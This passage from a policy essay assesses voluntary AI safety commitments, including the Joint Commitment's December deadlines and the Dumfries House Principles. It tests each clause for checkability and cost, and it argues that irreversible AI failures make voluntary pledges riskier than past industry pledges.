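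The talks had stalled before anyone signed the Joint Commitment, so it did not cause this failure, but it may have made a new attempt harder. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced officials' support for strict regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had discussed the idea with Zuckerberg, said after the lunch that a consensus on legislation was "elusive".

A federal law became more likely after the elections. Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027, and OpenAI already supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let in outside evaluators. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called for a separate AI regulator. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. The companies accepted deadlines a month after the elections.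 The threat model would predict this timing, but the task force's own timetable could also explain it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain obtained another set of promises in the same week. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises conferences, drafted them. The companies promised to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep it under human control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They express broad values and contain little that an outsider could check. Companies may well have signed because doing so required almost nothing of them.

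### A test of each clause

The table shows whether the Joint Commitment and its December deadlines have the features that helped the braking pledge succeed, and what firms would have to give up to keep each clause.

| Clause | Checkable act? | Date? | Outside tester? | Published result? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Partly: an unauthorised hack would be a clear failure, but "robust" has no definition | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes, through the auditor | Only the timetable | Low for existing controls, very high if a failure delays a model |
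| Internal team | Yes, the team either exists or does not | 31 December 2026 | No | No | Low, since large developers already employ safety staff |
| External auditor | Hiring one is checkable, the quality of the audit is not | 31 December 2026 to hire, none to finish | Yes, but the company chooses it | No, reports go to the board | Moderate: fees, staff time and access to secret systems |
| Board committee | Yes, if the company discloses the meeting | An aim of 31 January 2027 | No, though the directors are meant to be independent | No | Low, unless the committee stops a release |

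For each of the four clauses, a federal law is possible but uncertain while Trump is president. California's SB 53 is a partial substitute. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, so the state could act against a company that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls against biological weapons. The FTC could also treat such a claim as deception, though Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

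By this test, the companies will probably meet most of the deadlines, because most require only an appointment, a document or a meeting. Fixing a fault that an auditor later finds is more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal law would cost a company $10 billion and that meeting the deadlines cuts the chance of one from 30% to 25%. The company saves an expected $500 million and spends only $50 million on a team, an auditor and a committee. The auditor then finds that the controls do not work, and repairing them would delay the next model by two months, at a cost of $2 billion. If the repair cut the chance of a law by another five points, it would save only another $500 million, so the threat of a law would not be enough to justify the delay.

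The company might repair the controls anyway if it expected to pay for the damage. If there were a 30% chance of an incident that would cost it $6 billion in damages and lost customers, the repair would save a further $1.8 billion on average and be worth making. Publishing the auditor's report would have a similar effect, because customers and insurers could read it and the company would lose business over an unrepaired fault even before anything went wrong.

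The government could publish an annual table of the six companies at little cost, and the FTC did much the same for retail chains. The table could list who the auditor was, which models it examined, whether it finished before the company began using those models internally, and how many faults remained unresolved. The government could leave out details that would help an attacker.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

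Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, which should make voluntary agreements easier. Six companies can watch each other much more closely than thousands of websites can, and each knows that its refusal would be noticed. There were also few car makers, but their pledge covered almost the entire American market, whereas the Joint Commitment leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause applies here too, because a signatory worried about companies outside the agreement will hesitate to slow down in order to honor it.

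AI also changes much faster than cars or shops. The car makers took more than seven years to fit a device whose purpose stayed the same. An AI auditor might spend four months on a model that the company replaces in the fifth month. Wu would see this speed as a reason to rely on informal pressure, but such pressure works through repeated counts, and regulators may have time for only one or two before the models become far more capable. An audit can keep up only if it covers how the company develops models as well as each finished product.

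Finally, in most of the earlier cases, such as the sale of violent games to teenagers, failures were mild enough that regulators could learn from them. Some AI failures, such as a late model card, are also mild, but others can't be reversed. A company cannot recall model weights once a thief has copied them, and nobody can undo an epidemic that a model helped to start. If companies kept a voluntary promise nine times out of ten, that would be a great success for privacy notices, but it could be a disaster if the tenth case were a theft of weights or an epidemic.
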